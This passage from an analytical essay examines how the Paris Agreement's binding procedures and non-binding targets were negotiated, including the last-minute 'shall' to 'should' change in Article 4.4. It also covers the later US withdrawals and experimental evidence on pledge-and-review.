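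The EU also believed that a legal duty would change behaviour even without courts or penalties. As Bodansky describes the reasoning, officials who regard a rule as law feel some obligation to follow it, and other governments judge a breach of law more harshly than a broken political promise. Legal duties can also become part of ministries' routines, and they give campaigners something to invoke. Some negotiators wanted a binding agreement simply because they expected the public to see it as a success.

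Countries could not have agreed to a duty to "achieve" their pledges, because it would have given the pledges the same status as Kyoto's targets, which the United States, China and India had all rejected. The EU instead proposed requiring countries to "implement" their pledges, which in legal terms was an obligation of conduct rather than of result.

The United States did not think the difference between "implementing" and "achieving" a pledge was large enough, perhaps partly because of the form of its own pledge. It had promised a percentage cut in total emissions by 2025, and it is hard to see how a government could implement a percentage cut without achieving it. The two verbs would have been easier to separate for a country that had pledged to pass a particular law or build a number of solar plants.

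Werksman describes the main struggle over Article 4.2 as one between the United States and the governments that wanted a stronger text. China and India mattered less at this stage, despite their opposition to binding targets. According to Werksman, the emerging economies mainly feared obligations that would hold back their development, and the freedom to write their own pledges had largely eased that fear. China had itself proposed a duty to formulate and implement measures. But its position still affected the American one, because the United States could not politically accept a stricter legal duty than China's.

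Werksman's side, the EU, also had to guess what Obama could agree to without Senate approval, and he recalls that "no one could claim to fully understand these boundaries". The administration wanted to stay well within them. Werksman concedes that accommodating the administration would weaken the duty for every country. But an agreement that excluded the United States from the start was "unthinkable", so the EU tried to get the strictest wording the Americans would accept and then persuade its allies to support it.

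The United States had no legal duty to meet the pledge it had made at Copenhagen, but the Obama administration was adopting regulations to try to meet it. The EU took this as its model. Its negotiators could accept a treaty that obliged future US governments to make the same kind of effort, "to pursue, if not to achieve," their targets.

### Reading Article 4.2

Under the paragraph's first sentence, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges "that it intends to achieve". Under the second, parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of those pledges. Mitigation means limiting or reducing emissions.

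**"Each Party shall prepare, communicate and maintain"** places a legal duty on each state separately. Neither side disputed this wording, since the EU and the United States had both wanted strong procedural obligations. The word "maintain" means that a government must keep a pledge in place once it has submitted one.

The Paris Agreement refers to pledges that each country "intends to achieve". The EU could say that these words rule out a pledge made in bad faith, while the United States could say that an intention is not a promise. The American and Chinese presidents had also used the verb "intend" in their 2014 announcement.

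The agreement says that "Parties shall pursue domestic mitigation measures". The United States could tell its own lawyers that this added little, because the UNFCCC already required its parties to adopt such measures. It could also point out that "pursue" demands less than "implement". The plural "Parties" left room to argue that the duty was collective. The EU cared most about "shall", which made domestic climate action a legal obligation for both developing and developed countries.

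The word "aim" in "with the aim of achieving" gave the Americans a precedent that the Senate had already approved. Bodansky notes that the UNFCCC had used it for the return to 1990 emission levels, and that lawyers generally agree it created no obligation to get there. The EU gained a requirement that the UNFCCC did not contain, which was that each government direct its measures towards its own pledge. A few unrelated policies would arguably not be enough.

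Under the phrase "the objectives of such contributions", the measures must aim at the pledge's objectives, "whatever that might mean", as Bodansky puts it, rather than its specific content. A government that pledged a 26 per cent cut could argue that its objective was to reduce emissions substantially. The EU could answer that the objective of a numerical target is to reach that number.

Werksman thought these words created a specific duty of conduct, under which each country must take "identifiable steps" towards its pledge, while Bodansky thought they created no individual duty to implement the pledge. Bodansky's reading follows the choice of verb more closely, and it fits what the United States had refused to accept. But the International Court of Justice came closer to Werksman's reading in its 2025 opinion. If other courts and governments follow the opinion, the EU will have obtained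 much of what it meant by "implement", the word the United States rejected ten years earlier.

### The name and the registry

American negotiators avoided the word "protocol" from before Copenhagen. Nigel Purvis, a former US climate negotiator, told Wirth that governments widely understood by then that the name would complicate US participation. The United States proposed an "implementing agreement" in 2009 and referred to the "Paris agreement" in September 2014. The word "protocol" also appeared in the 1992 assurance to the Senate, so using another name gave opponents one less argument.

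Werksman calls the Agreement indistinguishable in legal form from the Kyoto Protocol, and its negotiators circulated the text in time to satisfy the six-month rule for protocols. Wirth saw some drawbacks to choosing a freestanding agreement of this kind, because the UNFCCC does not provide for one. The Paris Agreement uses the UNFCCC's conference, secretariat and amendment procedure, but he thought the relationship between the two treaties was not entirely clear. He was more concerned that the Agreement never mentions Kyoto, which could raise questions about whether the new system continues the old one.

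The place where countries record their pledges made a legal difference. Kyoto listed each country's target in an annex that was part of the treaty, so a government that ratified Kyoto also accepted its target. Under Article 4.12 of the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC secretariat records pledges in a public registry. Other countries do not adopt or ratify them, and a government can change its pledge without amending the treaty. Werksman says this supports the view that the content of a pledge is not part of the Agreement and so does not bind the country that made it.

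The registry closely resembles New Zealand's schedules "outside of" the agreement. It suited the United States because the president could join the treaty without accepting the American target as one of its terms. It also suited China and India because other governments could not negotiate or vote on Chinese and Indian targets. The EU and the small island states could at least insist that every country have a pledge and that every pledge be public.

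### Rules that could become stricter

New Zealand worried that self-set pledges might leave countries too much freedom. In a submission that August, New Zealand (2015) called it critical to set limits on "the flexibility implied by national determination". It wanted both the Agreement and the accompanying conference decision to include rules on reporting and on the pledges.

The final text did this by giving some later decisions legal force. A decision of the parties normally binds nobody. But several articles oblige countries to act "in accordance with" such decisions, and a decision under one of those articles binds them if its own wording is mandatory. Bodansky found three paragraphs in the Paris conference decision that use "shall" for countries:

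- Countries must submit each new pledge 9 to 12 months before the relevant conference. This became binding with the treaty, because Article 4.9 refers to the decision.
- They must follow common accounting guidance from their second pledge onwards. Article 4.13 would make this binding once the parties to the Agreement had confirmed it.
- Most countries must report at least every two years. Bodansky thought this was not binding in itself, because Article 13 has no general clause of the same kind, though it helps to show what "regularly" means in Article 13.7.

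Governments can therefore make much of the binding part of the Agreement more demanding without negotiating or ratifying a new treaty, but they have no similar way to make a country's target binding.

### The main provisions

Negotiators wrote the most precise duties for emissions. Werksman says individual duties on finance are weaker because many donor governments were unwilling, or constitutionally unable, to commit fixed sums in advance. The language on adaptation is even weaker because progress is hard to measure and many vulnerable countries feared that specific commitments would become a burden or a condition for receiving money.

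The table lists the provisions that best show the bargain. The final column is an interpretation based on the positions governments took in the talks.

| Article | Verb | Who is addressed | Binding? | Whose concern it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, first sentence | "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" a pledge | Each party | Yes | EU and United States: firm procedures |
| 4.2, second sentence | "shall pursue" domestic measures | Parties | Yes, as a duty of effort | EU: a link to the pledge; United States: no duty to achieve it |
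| 4.3 | "will represent a progression" | Each party's next pledge | Disputed; the International Court of Justice read it as prescriptive in 2025 | New Zealand and small island states: rising ambition |
| 4.4 | "should" adopt economy-wide targets | Developed countries | No | United States: no binding target |
| 4.4 | "are encouraged to move" towards such targets | Developing countries | No | China and India: room to develop |
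| 4.8 | "shall provide" information to explain the pledge | All parties | Yes | EU and New Zealand: comparable pledges |
| 4.9 | "shall communicate" a pledge every five years | Each party | Yes | EU, United States and least developed countries: regular renewal |
| 4.12 | "shall be recorded" in a public registry | No party; the secretariat keeps it | Yes, but it puts no duty on states | United States, China and India: targets outside the treaty |
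| 4.13 | "shall account for" pledges | Parties | Yes, probably for each one | EU and New Zealand: common accounting |
| 7.9 | "shall, as appropriate," plan for adaptation | Each party | Yes, with wide discretion | Vulnerable countries: attention to adaptation without fixed burdens |
| 9.1 | "shall provide" finance | Developed countries | Yes, arguably as a group | Developing countries: a continuing duty; United States: no new one |
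| 13.7 | "shall regularly provide" emissions and progress data | Each party | Yes | EU and United States: the same core reporting for all |
| 13.11 | "shall undergo" expert review | Each party's information | Yes | EU and United States: outside scrutiny, which Article 13.3 limits for China and India's benefit |

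## How did "shall" become "should" in Article 4.4?

On 12 December 2015 the French presidency gave delegates a final text in which Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with emission targets for their whole economies. The Americans refused to join unless "shall" became "should". The presidency called the word a clerical error, and a UN official read out the change in a list of minor corrections minutes before governments adopted the Agreement. Several negotiators from developing countries did not believe this explanation, and participants still give conflicting accounts. Lawyers disagree about whether the word would have forced Obama to seek the Senate's approval.

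### Two versions of one sentence

The UNFCCC secretariat issued the final draft as document L.9. Later that day, it issued the adopted text, *Adoption of the Paris Agreement* (2015), as L.9/Rev.1.

| Who is addressed | L.9, handed out at about 1.30 p.m. | L.9/Rev.1, adopted at 7.26 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets" | "should continue taking the lead", with the rest unchanged |
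| Developing countries | "should continue enhancing their mitigation efforts", and "are encouraged" to adopt economy-wide targets eventually | No change |

An absolute target limits a country's total emissions, unlike the intensity targets that China and India had pledged.

UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement* lists the errors that the secretariat fixed after the conference, such as "percent" instead of "per cent" and "Article" instead of "Articles". Article 4.4 is not on the list, which confirms that "should" was already in the text that governments adopted.

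### 12 December, hour by hour

*Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*, a report by Raman and Chiew for Third World Network, gives the most exact timetable. At about noon Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and president of the conference, opened a meeting of the Paris Committee, which was finalising the text. François Hollande and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, also spoke. Fabius told delegates that the draft struck a "delicate balance", and they applauded loudly before they had seen it. The secretariat handed out copies at about 1.30 p.m. Fabius planned to reconvene the committee at 3.45, but it did not meet until 5.30.

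Todd Stern says that he spotted the "shall" himself. He recognised the paragraph because his team had worked on it carefully with the French, and he expected it to say "should" (Harvey 2015, *Administration Officials Reflect on Paris Agreement*). *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman 2015), an eyewitness report, quotes John Kerry, who recalled saying, "We cannot do this, and we will not do this." Kerry said the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed.

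Kerry spoke to China first, then India, then Brazil, according to Climate Home News. Stern spent the afternoon trying to convince sceptical delegates that "this wasn't some special deal being done for the U.S." The French reportedly warned the Americans that reopening the text could bring down the whole deal, because India and others also wanted late changes. This detail comes from *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, a blog post by Lederman, an American law professor.

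Delegates gathered at 5.30 p.m. expecting to adopt the Agreement, but nothing happened. The Hill's *Climate deal delayed by possible typo* reports that some left the room to meet, and *How the world got a climate deal* (Valdmanis and Jarry, 2015) reports that Kerry and Fabius also left. The screens showing the session to thousands outside went dark. On the floor, small groups of delegates grew into huddles of 20 or 30.

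The European Union asked the LMDC, the group that included China and India, to accept "should". Gurdial Singh Nijar, the Malaysian lawyer who spoke for the group, described the conversation to Raman and Chiew. The Europeans explained that the Americans had said Congress would not pass an agreement with "shall" in it. Nijar's group replied that the United States had to solve its own problem with Congress. The group would consider the change only if the Americans raised the matter openly from the floor, which they did not do.

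Friedman watched two conversations that she thought settled the matter. In one, senior negotiators from Venezuela and China talked while Europeans crowded around them. In the other, near the stage, Kerry spoke with Xie Zhenhua, China's lead negotiator, while Stern, Fabius and the French climate ambassador, Laurence Tubiana, stood nearby. A senior EU official told Climate Home News that the Chinese team had stepped in and resolved the problem, and a State Department official backed this up. China was well placed to do so because it belonged to the group that was objecting. Harvard Law School's *Architect of the breakthrough*, a profile of Stern, says the huddles lasted 90 minutes.

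The committee finally met at about 7.15 p.m. Fabius asked an official to read out a list of typographical errors, and she read the change to Article 4.4 so quickly that few people in the hall noticed it. The committee sent the text to the full conference, which met immediately. "I see the reaction is positive, I hear no objection," Fabius said, as quoted in Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*. He brought down the gavel at 7.26 p.m.

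One country, Nicaragua, did object. Before the committee closed, its minister, Paul Oquist, raised his country's flag to speak, and Nijar says the Nicaraguans were shouting to be heard over the applause. Fabius did not call on them. Oquist spoke after the adoption and said he had not intended to block the Agreement, but had wanted to suggest changes and explain why Nicaragua could not support the consensus.

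Oquist said the pledges would lead to 3°C of warming, and he wanted to delete a paragraph of the conference decision that ruled out claims for liability or compensation. Neither complaint concerned "shall". Fabius replied that the report of the meeting would include Oquist's statement. If Fabius had let him speak first, other countries might have asked for changes of their own, which the French had been trying to avoid all afternoon.

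### Had "shall" been in play before?

Stern told Friedman that "shall" "had never been in play at all". Kerry said every earlier text had used different wording. The conference drafts support Kerry's statement but not Stern's.

The UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015) of 5 December offered two options for the paragraph on how duties would differ between countries. Under one option, developed countries "shall undertake" economy-wide absolute targets, while developing countries "should undertake" enhanced actions with financial support. The other option used "should" for all countries. The presidency's version of 9 December kept both options.

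By 9 p.m. on 10 December, the presidency had dropped the option with "shall". Its draft that evening said developed countries "should continue to take the lead". Any country that had already put forward an economy-wide target "should continue to do so", and all countries should aim to have one over time.

A binding duty for developed countries was therefore still an option until at least three days before the end of the talks. Stern was right only about the last stage. An Indian commentary in The Hans India (2016) made the opposite mistake. It claimed that earlier drafts "clearly indicated" "shall" and that the Americans had overlooked it, but the drafts had offered "shall" as one of two options and then removed it.

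L.9 also replaced the whole paragraph in the draft of 10 December with a new one that gave developed and developing countries a sentence each. The new paragraph used "shall" for developed countries and "should" for developing ones, as the abandoned option had. This makes Kerry's point weaker than it sounds, because almost all the wording was new, not just the verb. If Stern remembers correctly, the French and Americans had agreed on a version of the new paragraph with "should" sometime after the evening of 10 December.

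### Error or intent?

French and UN officials told delegations that a tired "legal scrubber", someone who checks the language of a legal text, had made the mistake in the early hours. Fabius also blamed a drafter's fatigue when he addressed the hall. A British official called it a typo. Kerry said the people responsible had realised that somebody had made a mistake, and "they accepted responsibility for it". Werksman, who negotiated for the EU, also records that the presidency took responsibility, but he puts "error" in quotation marks.

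Many developing-country delegates were unconvinced. "Frankly speaking, nobody's buying that," Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, the Democratic Republic of Congo's lead envoy, told Climate Home News. India's chief negotiator laughed off the question and suggested asking the secretariat and Kerry. A magazine later reprinted the Third World Network report, by Raman and Chiew, as *The Paris Agreement and the last-minute 'technical corrections'*, with an introduction that called the corrections a "ruse".

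On the weekend of the adoption, Stern thought "shall" was clearly a clerical error, but by the following Tuesday he was "still baffled", according to The Hill's *Negotiator*. That week he also said that somebody "in the French or secretariat system, decided to do that", because "You don't auto correct from 'should' to 'shall.'" The two descriptions are compatible if a drafter chose the word on purpose but did not know that it broke an understanding with the Americans.

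Nijar gives the most specific evidence that "shall" was not a simple slip. On the night of 11 December, the LMDC gave the French its list of "super-redlines", which included clearly different duties on emissions for rich and poor countries. He says that the next morning the presidency went through parts of the new text that seemed to meet these demands, and read out Article 4.4 with "shall" in it. His group found the paragraph "a little convoluted" but accepted it, as did the wider bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China. They were then shocked to be told that the word was a mistake.

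If this is accurate, the French may have offered "shall" to the LMDC as a concession without clearing it with Washington. But Nijar's account is also consistent with a drafting error. If a drafter had put the word in by mistake during the night, an official reading the text aloud a few hours later would have read it out. The presidency could also have been pointing to the paragraph's separate sentences for developed and developing countries, which survived the correction.

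Nijar went further when he spoke to Climate Home News that evening, saying the word "was negotiated to the end" and "discussed late last night". If so, "shall" was not a mistake, but he did not say who had discussed it or whether the French had agreed to anything. He also told Friedman, as delegates went in, that he expected the Agreement to pass "unless the U.S. objects to its own draft". Neither side was a neutral witness, because Nijar wanted to keep the word and the Americans wanted it removed.

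The presidency's explanation is weak evidence too, because the presidency had good reason to call "shall" an error whether or not it was one. If the United States had proposed an amendment, other countries could have demanded changes in return. Stern feared that some negotiators would treat the word as an opportunity "whether it was a mistake or not a mistake", and that nobody would be able to stop the text from unravelling. A correction avoided this problem because it implied that governments had never agreed to "shall".

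Fabius and Tubiana are unlikely to have knowingly put in a binding duty. They knew the American position, which Stern had set out in public more than a year earlier, and Fabius had warned that the agreement must avoid Congress. Doing so would have risked American participation for a word that the US lawyers were almost certain to notice. A careless or unauthorised choice by somebody more junior fits the evidence better, though the evidence doesn't identify the person or the reason.

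Later accounts have not ended the argument. Stern's 2024 memoir gives four pages to "shall" and "should", according to Earth.Org's review, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement by Todd Stern*. *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*, a book of insiders' recollections, includes chapters by Tubiana, Xie and Mpanu Mpanu. Its editors, Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues, warn that delegates give contrasting accounts of the incident, but they do not think anyone is deliberately hiding the truth.

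The LMDC had a fair complaint even if "shall" was an honest mistake. By Nijar's account, the group had accepted a package that included the word, and the presidency then removed it without a debate. But if the Americans and the French had already settled on "should", the Americans had an equally fair reply. The presidency had in effect left the two sides with different understandings of the same paragraph, and had only an afternoon to choose between them.

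### What would "shall" have required?

Article 4.4 contains no figures, and even with "shall" each country would still have written its own pledge. Several reports therefore went too far in saying that the word would have bound developed countries to make specific cuts. Whether "shall" would have bound the United States to meet its chosen figure depends on what it means to "undertake" a target.

Wirth points out that "undertake" in English can mean to begin or attempt something, or to promise to do it. On a mild reading, developed countries would only have had to put forward absolute, economy-wide targets. The United States had already done so, but it would have lost the freedom to switch to an intensity target like China's. On a stricter reading, developed countries would also have had to carry out their targets, a duty close to the one to "implement" that the Americans had rejected in the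 talks on Article 4.2.

Had "shall" stayed, the duty would have fallen only on developed countries. Werksman notes that the Agreement does not define "developed" or "developing", so it would also have been unclear which countries had the duty. This vagueness matters less under "should".

A binding duty to undertake economy-wide targets would have gone beyond what the US Senate approved in 1992, when it consented to the UNFCCC. Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC says that developed countries "shall adopt national policies" to limit their emissions, and that these policies will demonstrate that they are taking the lead. Developing countries could therefore argue that a binding duty to lead was nothing new, but the UNFCCC made only the policies compulsory and treated its emissions target as an aim.

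### Would the word have sent the Agreement to the Senate?

Lederman called the correction "constitutionally critical". He argued that "shall" would have created a binding obligation under international law, and that the American delegates apparently believed such an obligation needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses of Congress. With "should", the sentence set a non-binding goal that the president could accept alone.

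In an update to his post, Lederman clarified that the legal character of particular provisions mattered, not the form of the whole Agreement. The Earth.Org review confuses the two when it says "shall" would have turned the deal into a treaty.

Wirth thought there was "some—and perhaps considerable—room" to argue that the American reading was too cautious. He pointed out that "undertake" is ambiguous and that economy-wide targets are not necessarily binding. He also saw nothing to stop a president from promising, in an executive agreement, to enter into a binding commitment later. The United States had done something similar in 1980, when it signed a memorandum with Canada that promised to develop an agreement on air pollution.

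But Wirth also identified the best legal reason for caution, the word "continue". Obama's target may already have been close to the most that existing law could deliver. A binding promise to "continue" taking the lead would also have covered future targets, and the president might have lacked the authority to make it. Wirth found no public document in which the delegation explained its legal reasoning.

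The two lawyers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lederman was mainly describing what the administration believed, while Wirth was asking whether the law required that view. Wirth has a good case on the mild reading of "undertake", because the duty would only have been to announce a certain kind of target, and Bellinger had thought that duty too light to need the Senate's consent. On the strict reading, the duty would have needed legal authority that Obama probably lacked.

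Obama could not have guaranteed that others would choose the mild reading. He also could not have exempted the United States from Article 4.4 when joining, because the Agreement forbids reservations. The International Court of Justice has since read even the weaker verb "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive, and it would hardly have treated "shall" as less demanding. The caution looks sensible in hindsight, even though the law did not clearly require it.

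The political case for the change was much clearer. In October, the State Department had assured Senator Corker that it was not seeking binding targets. A sentence containing both "shall" and "emission reduction targets" would have looked like a breach of that assurance, however carefully lawyers explained the verb "undertake". Kerry gave this reason that night, saying that the delegation had kept to "what we promised to Congress and the American people".

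### Equal treatment

The Senate was not the only American concern. Werksman says the United States objected to "shall" both for its legal form and for how it divided developed from developing countries. Raman and Chiew's sources likewise said the Americans wanted the two groups to have the same legal status.

L.9 would have put a legal duty on the United States but only a recommendation on China. The Senate had opposed a larger version of this division before Kyoto. Replacing "should" with "shall" in the sentence on developing countries would have made the duties more equal, but China and India would have resisted it, and Obama would still have had a binding duty to defend. Changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on developed countries removed both the difference in legal force and the binding duty.

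The correction removed the legal difference between the two sentences but kept their different expectations for developed and developing countries. Developed countries are still expected to take the lead and to have absolute targets for their whole economies now, while developing countries are expected to move towards economy-wide targets over time. Nijar left the hall saying, "The U.S. gets what it wants." India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, whose country belonged to the same group, told the conference he was happy that the Agreement distinguished between developed and developing countries "across its elements".

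## What did the split gain, and what did it cost?

Negotiators made procedures binding but not targets so that the large emitters outside Kyoto's limits would join, and so that a US president could join without the Senate's consent. Both happened within a year, but the United States did not stay. It has left the Paris Agreement twice, and in February 2027 it is also due to leave the UNFCCC, a treaty the Senate approved. A binding target would probably not have kept the United States in, and Senate consent protects less against withdrawal than many people assume. Experiments on the Paris design show that pledges and reviews have some influence, but the experiments have not compared binding targets with non-binding ones.

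### How quickly governments joined

States submitted more than 180 pledges before the Paris conference, when the Agreement's text did not yet exist, though the pledges are often counted as one of its successes. Governments wrote them under the Warsaw decision of 2013, which left their legal status open. By 2015 the United States had been saying publicly for a year that targets should not bind, and few governments can have expected a court or committee to hold them to their targets. That expectation and the freedom to write their own pledges probably both encouraged governments to submit them, but nobody can separate the two effects.

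The Agreement came into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, while Kyoto had taken more than seven years. The United States signed the Agreement on 22 April 2016, according to 21st Century Chronicle, and formally joined together with China on 3 September. Acceptance by the two largest emitters did much to meet the requirement that the first parties account for 55 per cent of global emissions. The split deserves more of the credit here, because Obama could not have joined that year if he had needed the votes of 67 senators.

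Because the Agreement came into force quickly, its limits on withdrawal already applied when Donald Trump took office. Trump, who opposed the Agreement, was elected four days after it came into force. He announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but a country could not give notice for the first three years and then had to wait another year, so the earliest possible exit date was 4 November 2020. If the Agreement had still been waiting for enough parties when he took office, he could probably have taken back the US acceptance at once.

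### Two exits and one return

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama joins the Paris Agreement |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden accepts the Agreement again on his first day as president |
| 19 February 2021 | The return takes effect |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's second administration gives notice of withdrawal |
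| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |
| 27 February 2026 | The United States gives notice that it will leave the UNFCCC |
| 27 February 2027 | The exit from the UNFCCC is due to take effect |

The first exit took almost all of Trump's first term, and the United States was outside the Agreement for only 107 days. The second was much faster because the three-year bar no longer applied, so the administration had to wait only the one year of notice. The UN secretary-general, who receives such documents as the treaty's depositary, recorded the withdrawal in an official notice. That notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026.

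The US exit from the UNFCCC began with a February 2025 order for the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to identify treaties and organisations "contrary to the interests of the United States", Scientific American reported. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the country to withdraw from 66 of them, including the UNFCCC, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The one-year notice period began only on 27 February, when the UN received the formal notice, according to the depositary's record, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

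At the beginning of December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the UNFCCC, which legally requires it to report its emissions. In practice it has largely stopped taking part. For the second year running, its government did not attend the UN climate conference, held in November 2026 in Antalya, Turkey. Democratic lawmakers and governors went instead, after their party won that month's congressional elections. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports that they promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". They cannot keep this promise themselves, because only a president can submit the document that makes the country a party.

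The United States is the only country to have left the Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. It joins Iran, Libya and Yemen outside it, according to *U.S. Formally Exits Paris Climate Agreement for Second Time*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. It is also the first country to announce that it wants to leave the UNFCCC, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Some supporters of a weaker text had feared that binding law would scare states away. The weaker text has at least kept nearly all of them in, even after the departure of the United States, whose politics did much to shape it.

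### Would a binding target have lasted longer?

When Wirth warned in 2016 that a later president could drop Obama's non-binding target, he was imagining one who stayed in the Agreement. Trump withdrew from the whole Agreement, which also ended the US duties to report and to submit pledges, even though those duties were indisputably binding.

Wirth himself noted that most modern multilateral agreements let a state end its obligations by withdrawing. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told a senator that the United States could withdraw from an executive agreement if law or policy later changed. Canada had recently given notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, before the period covered by its binding target had ended, and it broke no law by leaving.

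A binding target might still have made a difference, because Obama's pledge was for 2025 and the United States was a party throughout that year. Trump's withdrawal notice in January 2025 came too late to take effect that year. If Obama's target had been binding, and if Biden had accepted it again on rejoining, the United States would have had to meet it or break international law. Canada avoided this choice by leaving the Kyoto Protocol in time.

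It is less clear what consequences a breach would have had. The Agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone, and a government that was already leaving would have had little reason to fear its criticism. Other countries might have trusted American promises less, but two exits gave them reason to do that anyway. A binding target might also have led Trump to leave sooner. In 2017 he could wait out the three-year bar on withdrawal while ignoring a target that had no legal force. If the target had been binding, he would have had more reason to look for a quicker way out, such as leaving the UNFCCC, which by 2017 required only a year's notice. Article 28 of the Paris Agreement treats a state that withdraws from the UNFCCC as having left the Agreement too.

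### Would a Senate vote have lasted longer?

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. One argument against letting the president decide alone is that a treaty usually has the same force as a statute, and the president has a constitutional duty to carry out statutes and cannot repeal them. Another is that it would be odd for a president to need the agreement of two-thirds of the senators to join a treaty but nobody's agreement to leave it. The argument for letting the president decide alone is that the president represents the country in its dealings with foreign governments, which include giving notice under a treaty's own withdrawal clause.

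The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in 1979, in *Goldwater v. Carter*. President Jimmy Carter had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan that the Senate had approved, and members of Congress sued, but the court dismissed the case. The largest group of justices, though not a majority, thought it was a political question that courts should not decide. Carter's decision stood, but the court never ruled that presidents have this power. Wirth thought the courts would be even less likely to review a president's decision to abandon a non-binding target.

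The UNFCCC exit is a new example, since Trump gave notice, without a vote, that the United States would leave a treaty the Senate had approved. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, calls this a "lawless move". It may be right about the law, but the notice period is still running. Unless a court or Congress intervenes before 27 February 2027, the United States will have left the UNFCCC the same way it left the Paris Agreement, which never had the Senate's consent.

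The United States will have been a party to the UNFCCC for more than 30 years, including the whole of Trump's first term, which is much longer than it belonged to the Paris Agreement. The Senate's consent may have given the UNFCCC some political protection, but the treaty also required so little that presidents who disliked climate policy had few reasons to leave. The two treaties differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the Senate vote mattered.

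Werksman gives a better reason to think that a vote would help. He argues that parliaments often pass or strengthen the laws that carry out a treaty when they ratify it, and that an agreement accepted by more than one branch of government can better survive a change of leaders. On this account, the domestic law is the main protection. A US president can withdraw from a treaty by sending a letter to the UN, but cannot repeal an act of Congress. Obama had only EPA rules, which later administrations and the courts largely undid. A Senate vote on the Agreement, without a new law from both houses, would not have prevented that.

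The executive route also made it easier to rejoin the Paris Agreement. In 2021 Biden needed only a signature and a 30-day wait. The next return will be harder because only parties to the UNFCCC can join, and the UNFCCC required the Senate's consent. A lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity thinks it would be nearly impossible to win a new two-thirds vote for the UNFCCC. The group also says the next president could reverse the withdrawal from the UNFCCC and re-enter, but that depends on whether the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid after the country has left, which no court has decided.

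Obama could not have won Senate approval for the Paris Agreement, so the realistic alternative was an agreement without the United States, as Kyoto had been. Compared with that, the executive agreement did fairly well. The United States has been a party for almost nine of the ten years since the Agreement came into force, and it was still a party in 2018, when governments adopted the detailed rules on reporting and review.

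Wirth suspected that the administration had also hoped to gain money by avoiding a fight with Congress. If so, the plan failed. Republicans introduced resolutions to refuse funding for the Green Climate Fund until Obama sent the Agreement to the Senate.

The disadvantage for other countries was less visible. The softer verbs in Articles 4.2 and 4.4 apply to every country that stayed in the agreement, and the parties would have to amend the treaty to change them. The International Court of Justice partly offset this in its 2025 advisory opinion by reading stricter duties into the pledges than many of the drafters had intended.

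### Do pledges and reviews change behaviour?

Researchers have since tested parts of Todd Stern's prediction that reporting and review would do most of the work without binding targets.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game for money in groups of five. Each player held 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the five players. Contributing a red chip therefore cost its owner €1 and earned the group only €0.25 in total.

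The players also faced a possible catastrophe that would take €20 from each of them. It was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, the risk fell steadily with each extra chip and reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing expensive red ones. Each player finished with €24 if everyone contributed everything, and with €14.50 if everyone acted selfishly.

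The groups chose a collective target, then each player made a non-binding pledge, and then the players contributed in two rounds. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everybody saw the average grades. The researchers varied when the grading happened: after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end.

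Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. When players graded one another after the pledges or between the rounds, contributions were not significantly higher than without review. Contributions were highest when players expected grades at the end, at 19 per cent above the groups with no review, which cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. But with only about ten groups of each kind, the result fell just short of statistical significance (P = .112). Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot gave a lot only some of the time.

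The game's review was in one way tougher than the Paris Agreement's, because players openly graded each other's pledges, which expert teams under the Agreement are not allowed to do. That makes the review's small effect on contributions more worrying. But the students played for real only once, in groups that had just been reshuffled, while governments meet every year and have reputations to protect. All the pledges in the game were non-binding, so the game did not test whether binding ones would have worked better.

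Pledges may also work through voters. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018, when the first US withdrawal was already under way. They asked a randomly assigned group to imagine that the country had joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent within ten years, and the other group to imagine that it had refused. Both groups then chose between no new laws and laws that would make the cut but cost the average household $32 a month.

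The share who preferred the cut was 64 per cent without a pledge and 78 per cent with one. Pledging increased support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, although the researchers had told everyone that the Agreement had no legal or economic penalties. They also found that a very high target reduced support for useful policies that fell short of it, while a very low one made modest policies look good enough.

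The 14-point difference is large for a promise without penalties, but it measures opinion about an imagined future. People in the pledge group were also told which policy would "honor" the promise and which would "violate" it, and real voters seldom get such a clear reminder. Most respondents favoured the cut even without a pledge, yet the government left the Agreement twice, so majority support for the cut was evidently not enough to keep the country in.

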